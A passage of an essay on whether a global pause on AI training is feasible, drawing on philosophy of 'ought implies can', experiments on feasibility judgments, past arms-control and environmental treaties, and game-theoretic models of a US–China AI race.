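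Philosophers also dispute the principle. In a common kind of counterexample, someone makes it infeasible to do what he ought to do. If a man borrows a friend's prized possession and burns it, he cannot return it, but it seems wrong that he could cancel his duty by destroying it. Other counterexamples involve people whose bad character prevents them from acting well, or who have duties that they cannot all fulfil. Southwood notes that these cases do not threaten his own view. The man may still owe his friend the possession, but he can hardly deliberate about whether to return it.

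The cases about character are the most relevant to politics. In 2016 Southwood imagined a country, Pecunia, where progressive taxation would modestly improve the position of the poor but is infeasible because most of the middle-class majority cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money. He feels torn about whether the Pecunians ought to adopt it anyway. Insisting that they ought to seems unworldly, but denying it seems to let them off too lightly.

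He resolves the conflict by distinguishing between two uses of "ought". The word implies feasibility when people use it to guide a decision, because they must be able to act on it, but not when they use it to criticise. If Bill truly cannot bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish, "I ought to stop" is no use to him in deciding what to do, but it doesn't follow that he is doing nothing wrong. Similarly, a critic could say that two governments are wronging the rest of the world by racing, even if neither could bring itself to stop.

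Another popular solution distinguishes what justice demands from what a state ought to do all things considered. The political theorist Joseph Carens, for example, argues that justice requires open borders while conceding that they are "not a practical proposal". On this view, feasibility limits what states ought to do on balance but not what justice asks of them. Southwood thinks the combination has a bizarre result, which he shows with an invented case:

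1. Justice demands that Australia eradicate all social hierarchies, but doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef, which is bad enough to outweigh the demand.
2. Eradicating them is also infeasible for an unrelated reason, say because the United States would invade.
3. Circumstances change, and the reef is no longer at risk. Nothing now outweighs justice, so on balance Australia ought to act.
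4. If states ought on balance to do only what is feasible, eradicating the hierarchies must have become feasible, although the United States would still invade.

A defender of the combination can avoid this problem by adding a condition, so that justice prevails only if nothing outweighs it and the act is feasible. Southwood objects that this doesn't explain why feasibility should matter to one "ought" and not the other. His own work suggests an answer, since an "ought" meant to guide people's decisions has to be one they can act on. The case is therefore less damaging than he thinks, but it does show that someone who calls a pause right in principle but not in practice should say whether something else outweighs it or it cannot be done.

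Estlund defends moral standards that people will probably never meet. His critics complain that such standards are meant for better people than us. He replies that if justice were only what we ought to do given how everyone will behave, a society whose institutions were the best possible response to widespread, vicious and incurable racism would be just, which is hard to believe. He also compares justice with financial prudence. Someone who has been careless with money ought to save more from now on, but only because she failed to meet an earlier requirement to save enough from the start.

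Estlund argues that such standards might require people to build certain institutions and comply with them, but that this doesn't mean people ought to build the institutions if nobody will comply. Similarly, the United States and China might together be required to sign and keep an AI pause agreement, even though the United States has no duty to sign one that China is sure to break. The joint requirement still holds, and it explains what is wrong when each government responds sensibly to the other's refusal.

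This defence covers arguments about what states ought to do, but not every treaty proposal. In an earlier paper that Southwood quotes, Estlund called any institutional proposal that ignores how people will behave "worthless". He also grants that very high standards can demoralise people as well as inspire them. A campaigner can cite Estlund to support the claim that justice requires a pause. If she also wants a government to adopt a particular draft treaty, she needs evidence that the parties would comply with it.

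### From "no state can impose a pause" to "no state should propose one"

No state can impose a global pause on all the others, but proposing one can still be within a state's jurisdiction as a deliberator. Similarly, nobody can get married alone, but people still think hard about whether to propose. A single government can decide to publish terms, invite inspectors, or promise to stop training if others do. It would succeed in doing these things if it tried, so on Southwood's account they are fitting objects of deliberation.

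The sceptic can answer that proposing a pause is only a means to achieving one, and that if China would almost certainly refuse, trying to achieve a pause this way is like throwing darts blindfolded. This is a fair reply. If the chance of acceptance is small enough, the government should not deliberate about how to achieve a pause. But it could still be worth deliberating about whether to make the offer, which might have other benefits, such as revealing what terms China would accept. Carey notes that people may even have a duty to pursue an impossible goal if the pursuit itself leads to good results, though they never have a duty to achieve it. A sceptic could argue that the offer would do harm, but that would be an objection to its merits rather than its feasibility.

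States can also deliberate together, unless their disagreement is intractable. Southwood argues that parties with no means of making a joint decision cannot, as things stand, decide on the joint act, so it is not a fitting object of deliberation for them. But if they somehow began to deliberate together, their circumstances would have changed, and the act might then be open to them. The United States and China already have the means to make joint decisions, and states that lack them can deliberate about creating them.

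Estlund's example of the two doctors, Slice and Patch, shows what is right about the inference. Slice is right not to cut, because Patch will not stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch because Slice will not cut. Estlund still believes they are able to save the patient together, and that the patient is gravely wronged. He contrasts them with two strangers in separate rooms, each facing 1,000 numbered buttons, who can save a life only by pressing the same number. The strangers are unable to do it because neither knows which button the other will press, whereas each doctor knows what her part is.

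Governments considering a pause are more like the doctors, since each would know from a draft treaty what it had to do. The example supports a state's refusal to pause alone, just as it supports Slice's refusal to cut alone, but it gives Slice no reason to avoid telephoning Patch.

### Can anyone judge feasibility without debating it?

In easy cases, people can tell that something is impossible without debating it, as with a perpetual-motion machine. If every exclusion required a full debate, agendas would be too long to use. Judging feasibility without debate is difficult when people disagree about the facts or do not yet have them.

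On Southwood's account, whether an act is worth deliberating about depends on the facts, not on what people reasonably believe. If rescuers reasonably but wrongly believe that ten trapped miners are alive, it is rational for them to deliberate about how to save them, but the deliberation is misplaced because no decision can succeed. If the miners are alive but the rescuers reasonably believe they are dead, saving them is still worth deliberating about, although the rescuers have no reason to think so. A government convinced that China would refuse every offer could be similarly mistaken, and its confidence does not make a pause infeasible.

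Finding out whether a pause is feasible takes investigation, some of which looks much like debate. People must first say what they mean by a pause, since a short or narrow one may be feasible when a long or broad one is not. They usually find the more workable version by proposing one, hearing objections and changing it. Analysts can do much of this without anyone making a decision, so a cabinet could leave a pause off its agenda while officials study it. But analysts cannot learn everything about the other side by study alone, because governments often do not know what they would accept until someone makes them an offer.

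If, as Southwood suggests, the chance of success that a policy needs depends on how much is at stake, people cannot tell whether a pause belongs on the list until they have some idea of how dangerous AI is. But that danger is one of the main things they would debate if a pause were on the list. A rough estimate of the danger is enough for policies that are almost certain to work or to fail. For policies in between, people may have to discuss the merits before they can say whether the policy is feasible enough to discuss, which removes much of the appeal of settling feasibility first.

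If people wrongly think they can do something, deliberating about how to do it gives them a chance to discover the error, but if they wrongly think they cannot, they stop looking for a way. Southwood warns in a footnote that errors of this second kind are "shielded from deliberative scrutiny" and therefore especially likely to persist. A cabinet that drops a pause from its agenda can reduce the danger by recording the obstacle it had in mind and asking someone outside the decision to check periodically whether that obstacle is still there.

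## How often are judgments of infeasibility wrong?

The argument for leaving a pause out of debate assumes that people can reliably judge a policy's chances before debating it. Experiments can test what influences such judgments, and governments have sometimes adopted policies that people had called impossible.

### Moral views and judgments of what is possible

In several experiments for *Feasibility and Normative Penetration* (2024), Matthew Lindauer and Southwood found signs that people's moral attitudes influence their judgments about feasibility, at least in some cases. This influence on answers to questions that don't look like moral ones is called normative penetration. Earlier experiments had found it in judgments about whether someone caused a result or acted intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood think the best explanation is that people confuse the question they were asked with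 another that their moral attitudes make more salient. For example, an opponent of a pause who is asked whether governments could do it might instead answer whether they should. A supporter could make the same mistake and be too optimistic.

Haste seems to make a similar confusion worse. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Jonathan Phillips recruited people online and asked them what a person in a given situation could possibly do. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* describes the 144 possibilities they judged. Some were ordinary, such as taking a taxi, and some were physically impossible, such as levitating. Others were immoral, such as hijacking a car, or irrational, such as selling one's car to pay for a ride to the airport. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit. Those in a hurry were more likely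 to call the immoral acts impossible. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that this habit is practical, because people shouldn't do such things anyway and can save time by ignoring them.

The experiment is a reason to trust quick judgments of infeasibility less than considered ones, and people often dismiss a policy quickly, in conversation or while skimming a list of options. But hijacking a car is very different from signing a treaty, and most people who write about a pause have spent more than 1.5 seconds thinking about it. Neither set of experiments measures how often judgments about real policies are wrong.

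It is sometimes reasonable to let a policy's merits affect a judgment of its feasibility. *Do Normative Facts Matter... to What is Feasible (2020)* argues that an option's moral qualities can affect whether people are able to carry it out. The paper opens with Alexander Hamilton's remark that assuming everyone is corrupt is nearly as great an error as assuming everyone is upright. If at least some people do what they think is right, a tax they consider fair will be easier to collect than one they consider unjust. Similarly, governments that thought a pause was right would be more likely to keep to it. Someone who reasons this way should be able to say whose behaviour the policy's merits would change, and how.

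### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and thousands of other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In late 1986 governments began negotiating a treaty to control CFCs.

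In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that "few gamblers would have wagered" on the talks succeeding. He recalled that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or were unfeasible. The European Community, the main opponent of controls, relied largely on data from a few manufacturers. Benedick's team came across an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Other opponents questioned the need for controls. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, Richard Heckert, the head of the American chemical company DuPont, wrote to the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

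Benedick gives scientists most of the credit for changing governments' minds. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the finding seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the drop because computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. But governments signed the treaty in September 1987, six months before scientists announced proof that CFCs were responsible for the ozone hole. Science can therefore better explain why governments later strengthened the treaty than why they signed it. Maxwell (1997) thinks the participants oversimplified the story, and emphasises DuPont's pursuit of its own economic interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home.

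The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. Its members later extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90, and by 2010 they had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer has slowly begun to recover.

The companies developed many of the substitutes only after governments agreed to the treaty. MIT Technology Review reports that DuPont, by its own account, spent $500 million on them over the next few years. So the European governments may have been partly right in 1986 that alternatives didn't exist. But they were wrong to treat the available substitutes as fixed, because a treaty would give companies a reason to invent more.

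### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. NATO planned to station American missiles there in response. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel that plan if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this class. The offer became known as the zero option.

Thomas Graham, who served on the American delegation, recalled twenty years later that the proposal "was seen as impossible and ridiculous" (ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016)). The Soviet Union would have had to destroy missiles it had already deployed in return for a promise that the United States would not deploy its own two years later. Graham says people saw the offer as an attempt to sabotage the talks. The historian Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that officials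 disagreed about whether the administration had designed the offer to be rejected. Time reported during the talks that the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had argued for a more modest deal that let the Soviet Union keep some SS-20s. This fits Graham's account, although it doesn't prove that Haig thought the original proposal was impossible.

The sceptics were right for several years. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains why a treaty that had not been possible between 1981 and 1983 became possible between 1985 and 1987. Gorbachev doubted that his country should spend so much on its military while its economy was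 in serious trouble, and Reagan became more interested in reducing arms in his second term. NATO had also gone ahead with the deployment, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to trade away its own missiles.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* credits the American deployments. They clearly mattered, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviets first responded by leaving the talks. Bohlen and colleagues' account fits the timing better because it includes the change of Soviet leader.

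Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and within three years of its entry into force the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They also allowed each other on-site inspections, another American demand that Graham says people had thought unattainable. The treaty lasted about three decades. According to Kieninger, Russia began in 2017 to deploy a missile that violated it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

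A more moderate proposal had failed earlier. In the summer of 1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods above Geneva. It would have left both sides with some missiles, and Washington turned it down. Peter Swiers, a State Department official who opposed it, thought it would have been very hard to verify, because either side could hide mobile missiles or keep producing them. Under a complete ban, a single sighting would prove a violation. The more extreme proposal was therefore easier to verify, even though it demanded more of both governments. Similarly, a full pause on AI training might be easier to verify than a limit on its pace.

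### The Mine Ban Treaty

*The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams 1999) says that most governments and militaries called the campaign utopian when it began in 1992. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the Nobel Peace Prize for it, so she had some reason to remember the opposition as overwhelming. But she is not the only source for the early doubts. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, announced that he would conclude a treaty within 14 months. *The Ottawa Process* cites officials in his own ministry who recalled much criticism from the government representatives in the room.

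According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Land Mines*, Axworthy sidestepped traditional diplomacy and invited governments to a separate conference to agree on a ban. Governments that opposed a ban could stay away, but could not prevent the others from signing. In December 1997 officials from 122 countries signed the treaty, which prohibits the use, production and export of anti-personnel mines. It took effect in March 1999.

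Dzheripa (2026) notes in *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* that the United States, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Ottawa Treaty. Russia hasn't joined either. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland reconsidered and left the treaty, the last of them in February 2026. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

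Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The figure includes casualties from other explosives left behind by war, so it overstates the harm from mines. It also cannot show how many people mines would have killed without the treaty.

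The sceptics of 1992 were wrong if they meant that governments would never sign a ban, because governments signed the treaty within five years. But if they meant that the major military powers would never give up mines, they have been right so far.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even harder to judge. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, credits the treaty and related agreements with dissuading many countries from seeking nuclear weapons and helping to avoid nuclear war. The Washington Free Beacon notes that four countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty, and argues that American power did more than the treaty to stop others from doing so.

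The *Free Beacon* compares the treaty's record with a world in which nuclear weapons stopped spreading, while PauseAI compares it with one in which they spread much further. PauseAI's comparison is plausible. In March 1963, five years before the treaty opened for signature, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, far fewer than he feared, but we cannot tell from the number alone how much of the difference is due to the treaty rather than to American protection, the cost of a bomb or a lack of interest. Whatever the cause, anyone who said in the 1960s that the number of nuclear states could not stay low was wrong, although it was right to say that a treaty could not stop every determined state.

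### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The ozone, missile and landmine treaties are famous partly because the policies succeeded, so they don't show that people who call a policy infeasible are usually wrong. Few people write histories of proposed treaties that diplomats called unrealistic and that were then forgotten.

Judgments of infeasibility can seem wrong far more often than they are if historians are more likely to write about the proposals that succeeded. Suppose that experts call 1,000 proposals infeasible and 20 of them succeed anyway, so the experts were wrong in 2% of cases. If historians write about 15 of the 20 successes but only 15 of the 980 failures, someone who read all their books would conclude that the experts were wrong half the time.

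PauseAI's list of precedents has this problem, because it names eight treaties, declarations and institutions and presents all of them as achievements. One is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which PauseAI says 185 states have signed. The list omits that the Soviet Union also signed and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. It also leaves out the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union refused to accept. A campaign group may reasonably choose encouraging examples, and one success is enough to refute the claim that states never agree to give up a weapon. But we can't use such a list to estimate how often states agree to do so.

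Critics can select cases too, and make arms control look hopeless by mentioning only the Soviet programme and the countries now leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a mistake. A diplomat who says that a treaty is impossible is wrong if governments sign it, but if she gives it a 5% chance, its success doesn't show that she was wrong, because one in twenty such treaties should succeed. To test her judgment, someone would have to collect many of her forecasts and check whether about 5% of the policies to which she gave a 5% chance came about. People who call a policy "unrealistic" or "utopian" don't give a probability to check. They rarely give a date either, so the sceptics of 1981 can claim that they only meant the next few years.

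The evidence about what people believed also comes largely from the winning side. Benedick and Williams both worked for the treaties whose early prospects they describe as bleak, and Graham was speaking after the zero option had become a treaty. People who worked for a treaty may exaggerate the odds they overcame. Benedick's claim is still plausible, because he named the governments that opposed controls and their opposition was official policy. But "few observers believed" is weaker evidence than predictions written down in 1986 would be.

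Finally, some mistakes go undetected, because officials who wrongly drop a workable policy never learn that it would have worked. A bank has a similar problem judging whether it rejects too many borrowers, because it sees only whether the people it lent to repaid their loans. We mostly know about mistakes where somebody ignored a judgment of infeasibility and succeeded. The true number could be higher, and selecting famous successes does not correct for this.

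A better record would include proposals regardless of whether they succeeded. Researchers could take every treaty proposed in a given forum over some decades, find what officials said at the time about its chances, and count how many took effect and lasted. People who now doubt that a pause is feasible could help by stating a probability and a date, such as a 3% chance that the United States and China sign an agreement to pause by 2035.

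### Climate research on political feasibility

Climate researchers have gone further than most in trying to judge political feasibility systematically. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp (2020) accept that keeping global warming below 1.5°C is technically possible, and ask whether it is politically feasible. They break this question into what has to be feasible, when and where, and for whom. For the 1.5°C target, this means listing the actions required, estimating their economic and political costs, and asking whether the countries concerned can bear them.

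This approach deliberately gives less weight to how much people would benefit from a policy or how strongly they want it. Jewell and Cherp think the usual focus on benefits and motivation "mistakes desirability for feasibility", which is close to the confusion Lindauer and Southwood found in their experiments. They conclude that the actions cost too much for the countries that would have to take them. Costs may fall and capacities may grow, but probably not in time to keep warming within the target. They concede that the evidence on political feasibility "is not systematic".

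A later method uses more history. *The feasibility of climate action* borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between an inside and an outside view. Someone who takes the inside view treats the problem as unique, looks for the barriers in its way and asks how people could overcome them. Someone who takes the outside view finds similar cases from the past and asks how they turned out. The paper describes a way to combine them, called a feasibility space:

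1. Researchers choose past cases that resemble the proposed action.
2. They measure how each case turned out, along with the characteristics that seem to matter.
3. They map the proposal alongside these cases, to see whether anyone has achieved something comparable under similar conditions.

In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, Jessica Jewell explains that she hopes to make feasibility "something measurable" by studying records of how different technologies have spread in different countries. These records show what has been politically achievable as well as technically possible. For example, if a scenario required a country to expand a technology faster than any country ever had, a researcher would have a definite reason to doubt it.

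The researchers compare proposals with precedents, not old predictions with their outcomes, so their work doesn't show how often judgments of infeasibility are wrong. It does give sceptics a better way to argue, because they have to name their precedents and others can check them.

The method is weaker when a policy is new. The INF Treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, so nobody in 1981 could have pointed to a precedent. Benedick likewise considered the Montreal Protocol unlike earlier environmental agreements, which had responded to harm that had already happened. A forecaster who relied on close precedents would have given both treaties poor odds. PauseAI is right that "everything that ever happened had a first time", but being unprecedented doesn't make a policy more likely, and most things that have never happened still don't happen the next year.

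### What carries over to a global pause

A feasibility space for a pause would contain far fewer past cases than one for wind power. Technologies have spread through many countries, but only a handful of treaties between great powers resemble a pause at all. People could also dispute which characteristics to use. The following comparison is based on who had to agree, what they gave up and what they still had afterwards.

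| Agreement | Who had to agree | What they gave up | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The main producing countries, then nearly everyone | A cheap chemical with thousands of uses | Substitutes that did the same jobs |
| INF Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Their long-range nuclear weapons |
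| Mine Ban Treaty | Only the states that wanted to | Anti-personnel mines | Their other weapons, and a right to leave at six months' notice |
| Global pause | At least the United States and China | The training of more capable AI models | Existing models, which they could keep running |

The INF Treaty is the closest political precedent, because two hostile superpowers accepted intrusive inspections and gave up weapons they valued. But Bohlen and colleagues argue that the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons served as "strategic insurance". If the Soviet Union had hidden a few SS-20 missiles, the United States could still have deterred an attack. A government that thinks a lead in AI would be decisive has no such insurance against a rival that secretly trains a better model. The treaty is therefore a stronger precedent for people who think a small lead in AI would matter little.

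The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for acting on a danger that scientists have not yet proved. Governments accepted large immediate costs because of a theory, when measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the inhabited parts of the northern hemisphere. A few large companies made much of the ozone-depleting chemicals, as is the case with AI chips. Governments also shared a scientific assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries, and Benedick says the probable consequences of losing the ozone layer were "strikingly clear" to negotiators. Experts on AI disagree much more about what would happen without a pause.

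The Montreal Protocol and an AI pause also differ in how well substitutes work. Refrigerators without CFCs still keep food cold, so consumers lost little once companies had developed alternatives. A pause would block better models, and no harmless substitute could do everything those models would have done. Existing models could provide much of the value, but they would not satisfy a government that wants to overtake its rival. However, PauseAI observes that a pause, unlike the Montreal Protocol, would not take away products that people already use.

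The Ottawa method would not work for a pause, because a pause without the United States and China would leave most frontier training untouched. The mine ban also lacked both countries, but it still committed more than a hundred others to giving up mines. PauseAI suggests that a ban in the United States alone would be enough at first, because China seems to be far behind. But MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so such a ban would gain little time unless China joined soon.

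The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are more relevant to a pause than the treaty's negotiation. The five countries that withdrew had complied for years, but left when a neighbour outside the treaty became more threatening. A pause that did not include a capable and hostile state would face the same pressure, even if every member had signed in good faith.

The zero option shows why we should not infer too much from a current refusal. An American official who said in 1982 that Moscow would not accept zero was right about the Soviet leaders he was dealing with. If he had told his government to stop preparing for Soviet acceptance, he would also have been predicting the decisions of leaders who had not yet come to power. Similarly, a sceptic who says today that Washington and Beijing will not sign a pause has good evidence about the next year or two, but much less about the next ten.

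## Can calling a policy infeasible make it so?

A forecast about people can change what they do. Even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The argument for leaving a global pause out of debate assumes that calling a pause infeasible doesn't affect its chances. Whether that is true depends largely on why governments refuse to pause. If a government would stop training new models as long as its rival did too, its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do, and talk can change that expectation.

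### The stag hunt

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather have half a stag than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry.

Suppose two governments must each choose between restraint on AI and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows what one government gets from each outcome in the stag hunt and in two other games. The other government's payoffs mirror these, and the units are arbitrary.

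| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, both governments do best if both restrain themselves. But neither will do so unless it is confident enough about the other. Let p be the probability that the other government restrains itself. Then:

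- restraint is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average;
- racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average.

Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means that p must be above 2/3.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. Both hold back and get 4. Now suppose that respected advisers in both capitals announce that the other side will never stop, and each government lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. The technology, the danger and what both governments want are all unchanged. The advisers will appear to have been right, and neither government can tell from the race that the other would have preferred to stop.

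The advisers have this power only because the governments' estimates were close to 2/3. Both governments would still have restrained themselves if the advisers had lowered the estimate from 95% to 85%, and both would have raced anyway if it had started at 20%. In reality, a columnist who calls a pause infeasible probably has little effect on either government, since both have diplomats and intelligence agencies to advise them. A leader's words matter more because they are also evidence of his intentions. When President Trump says slowing down is out of the question, Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint.

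Better inspections can reduce how much trust the governments need. If inspectors would discover a breach early enough for the government that showed restraint to resume training, that government's payoff might be 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be worth 1 + 3p and would be the better choice whenever p was above 1/2.

### When trust is not enough

If a government gets 5 instead of 3 from racing alone, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects its rival to hold back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore does better by racing whatever it expects the rival to do, so more optimism about the rival will not produce a pause.

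An enforceable agreement could sustain mutual restraint. Suppose a government that races while the other keeps the agreement faces a penalty if inspectors catch it. Mutual restraint can hold only if the expected penalty is at least 1, because otherwise cheating still yields more than the 4 from mutual restraint. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so if inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the loss must be at least 2.

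Even then, expectations matter. An expected penalty of exactly 1 removes a government's reason to cheat, but the government would also have no reason to comply unless it were certain that the other side would. An expected penalty of 2 lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3, which turns the game back into the original stag hunt. Each government then has reason to comply if it believes the chance of the other complying is above 2/3. So people who say that a treaty is bound to collapse could help cause its collapse, even after engineers have solved most of the verification problem.

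In a deadlock, a government prefers a race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it thinks it will win or that the danger is small. Telling it that its rival is ready to stop changes nothing, because it would rather race whatever the rival does. Somebody would have to offer it something in return for stopping, or convince it that racing is more dangerous than it thought. Convincing it requires a debate about the merits of a pause. If people exclude a pause from debate because governments are in a deadlock, they give up one of the main ways of ending the deadlock.

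### Which game are the United States and China playing?

A commenter on an online forum used the three games to sort the actors in the AI race. The commenter wrote that a global pause would be "trivial" if all of them saw the race as a stag hunt and knew that the others did too. If some saw it as a prisoner's dilemma, the question would be the technical one of whether anyone could design a treaty strong enough to prevent secret cheating. Actors in a deadlock would need other incentives. The commenter guessed that employees of the AI companies are divided among the three groups, that the companies themselves see a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and that the American government is in a deadlock. The commenter had no idea where to put China.

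These are one person's guesses, and "trivial" is too strong, since two governments that both want a pause may still each fear that the other will back out. But the sorting is useful because each group needs a different remedy. It also shows that we can't tell which of the three games two governments are in just from seeing them race.

Trump's statements support different readings. His worry that China would catch up is a reason not to stop alone, and would largely disappear if China also stopped. His claim that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds more like a description of a deadlock, or at least of a prisoner's dilemma with a very large reward for cheating.

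Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the two powers are really in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from racing advocates' belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and whoever did control it could overthrow democracy at home. A state that cares about its survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and race only if it believes others will.

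This is a good reply to people who want to race only for safety reasons. But it assumes, as Katzke and Futerman do for the sake of argument, that governments are well informed about superintelligence and put survival first. A government that wants dominance, or is sure it can keep control, may still prefer to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out the formulas behind the four-situation model that The New Indian Express described. These show how bad a catastrophe would have to be for expectations to matter. They measure the cost of losing control of AI in multiples of the value of winning safely, and assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the formulas give the following results:

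- if the cost is below about 1.6, each state races whatever it expects the other to do;
- if the cost is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race;
- if the cost is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race.

So pessimism can cause a race over a wide range of values. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence shrinks the range to between about 0.8 and 2.2. Under the original assumptions, the range disappears once the leader has more than about a 79% chance of winning an ordinary race, because at least one of the states then always has a best choice that does not depend on what it expects.

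The model's numbers are only rough, because it has just two players who each choose once, and nobody knows the real values. But it suggests that persuading governments of the danger could achieve more than persuading them to trust each other. A government that thought losing control would be a hundred times as bad as winning would be good would not need to trust its rival at all.

Pessimism may also affect whether China races at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is now trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology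 industry, which has an interest in policies that favour competition, and that the American government has loosened its own controls on advanced chip sales to China.

China's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it is doing in secret, and some of it looks unrestrained. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials who hear this may reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that China will race, even though a company's ambitions are not government policy. Chinese officials can likewise infer from American companies' ambitions that the United States is more likely to race.

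### Do people misjudge what others support?

Expectations do more harm when they are wrong. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people share the same mistaken belief about what most others think. The best evidence comes from climate policy.

*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 American adults in the spring of 2021. Respondents estimated what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies, including a carbon tax and a Green New Deal, and the researchers compared their answers with polls that described the policies in the same words. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but the average estimates were between 37% and 43%. People in every state underestimated support, and those with doctorates were hardly more accurate than those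 who had never finished high school.

People generally guess too low when the true percentage is high, so some of the gap may have little to do with climate politics. But if people's guesses had only moved towards the middle, the averages would have stayed above 50%. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people may also be remembering older, more conservative public opinion, or judging the country by their own state and the news they watch.

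People outside the United States make the same mistake. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva et al., 2024) draws on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% of the world's population would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. When asked what share of their fellow citizens would do so, people guessed 43% on average, and Our World in Data notes that they guessed too low in every country. The paper also found that people are conditional cooperators, who are more willing to contribute when they expect others to. As in the stag hunt, false pessimism about others can therefore make people less willing to contribute themselves.

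The error may be smaller for some policies. In *Regional variation in social norm nudges*, 7,191 people estimated, on a five-point scale, how strongly others supported the European Union's climate goals. They underestimated support by only 0.15 points for the modest goals and 0.19 for the ambitious ones.

It is also easy to support something in a survey. In Carbon Brief's interview *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, Andre and colleagues warned that willingness to contribute is not the same as support for a particular policy, which depends on details such as whether people think the policy is fair. Some respondents who gave low estimates may have sensibly predicted that others would not really pay.

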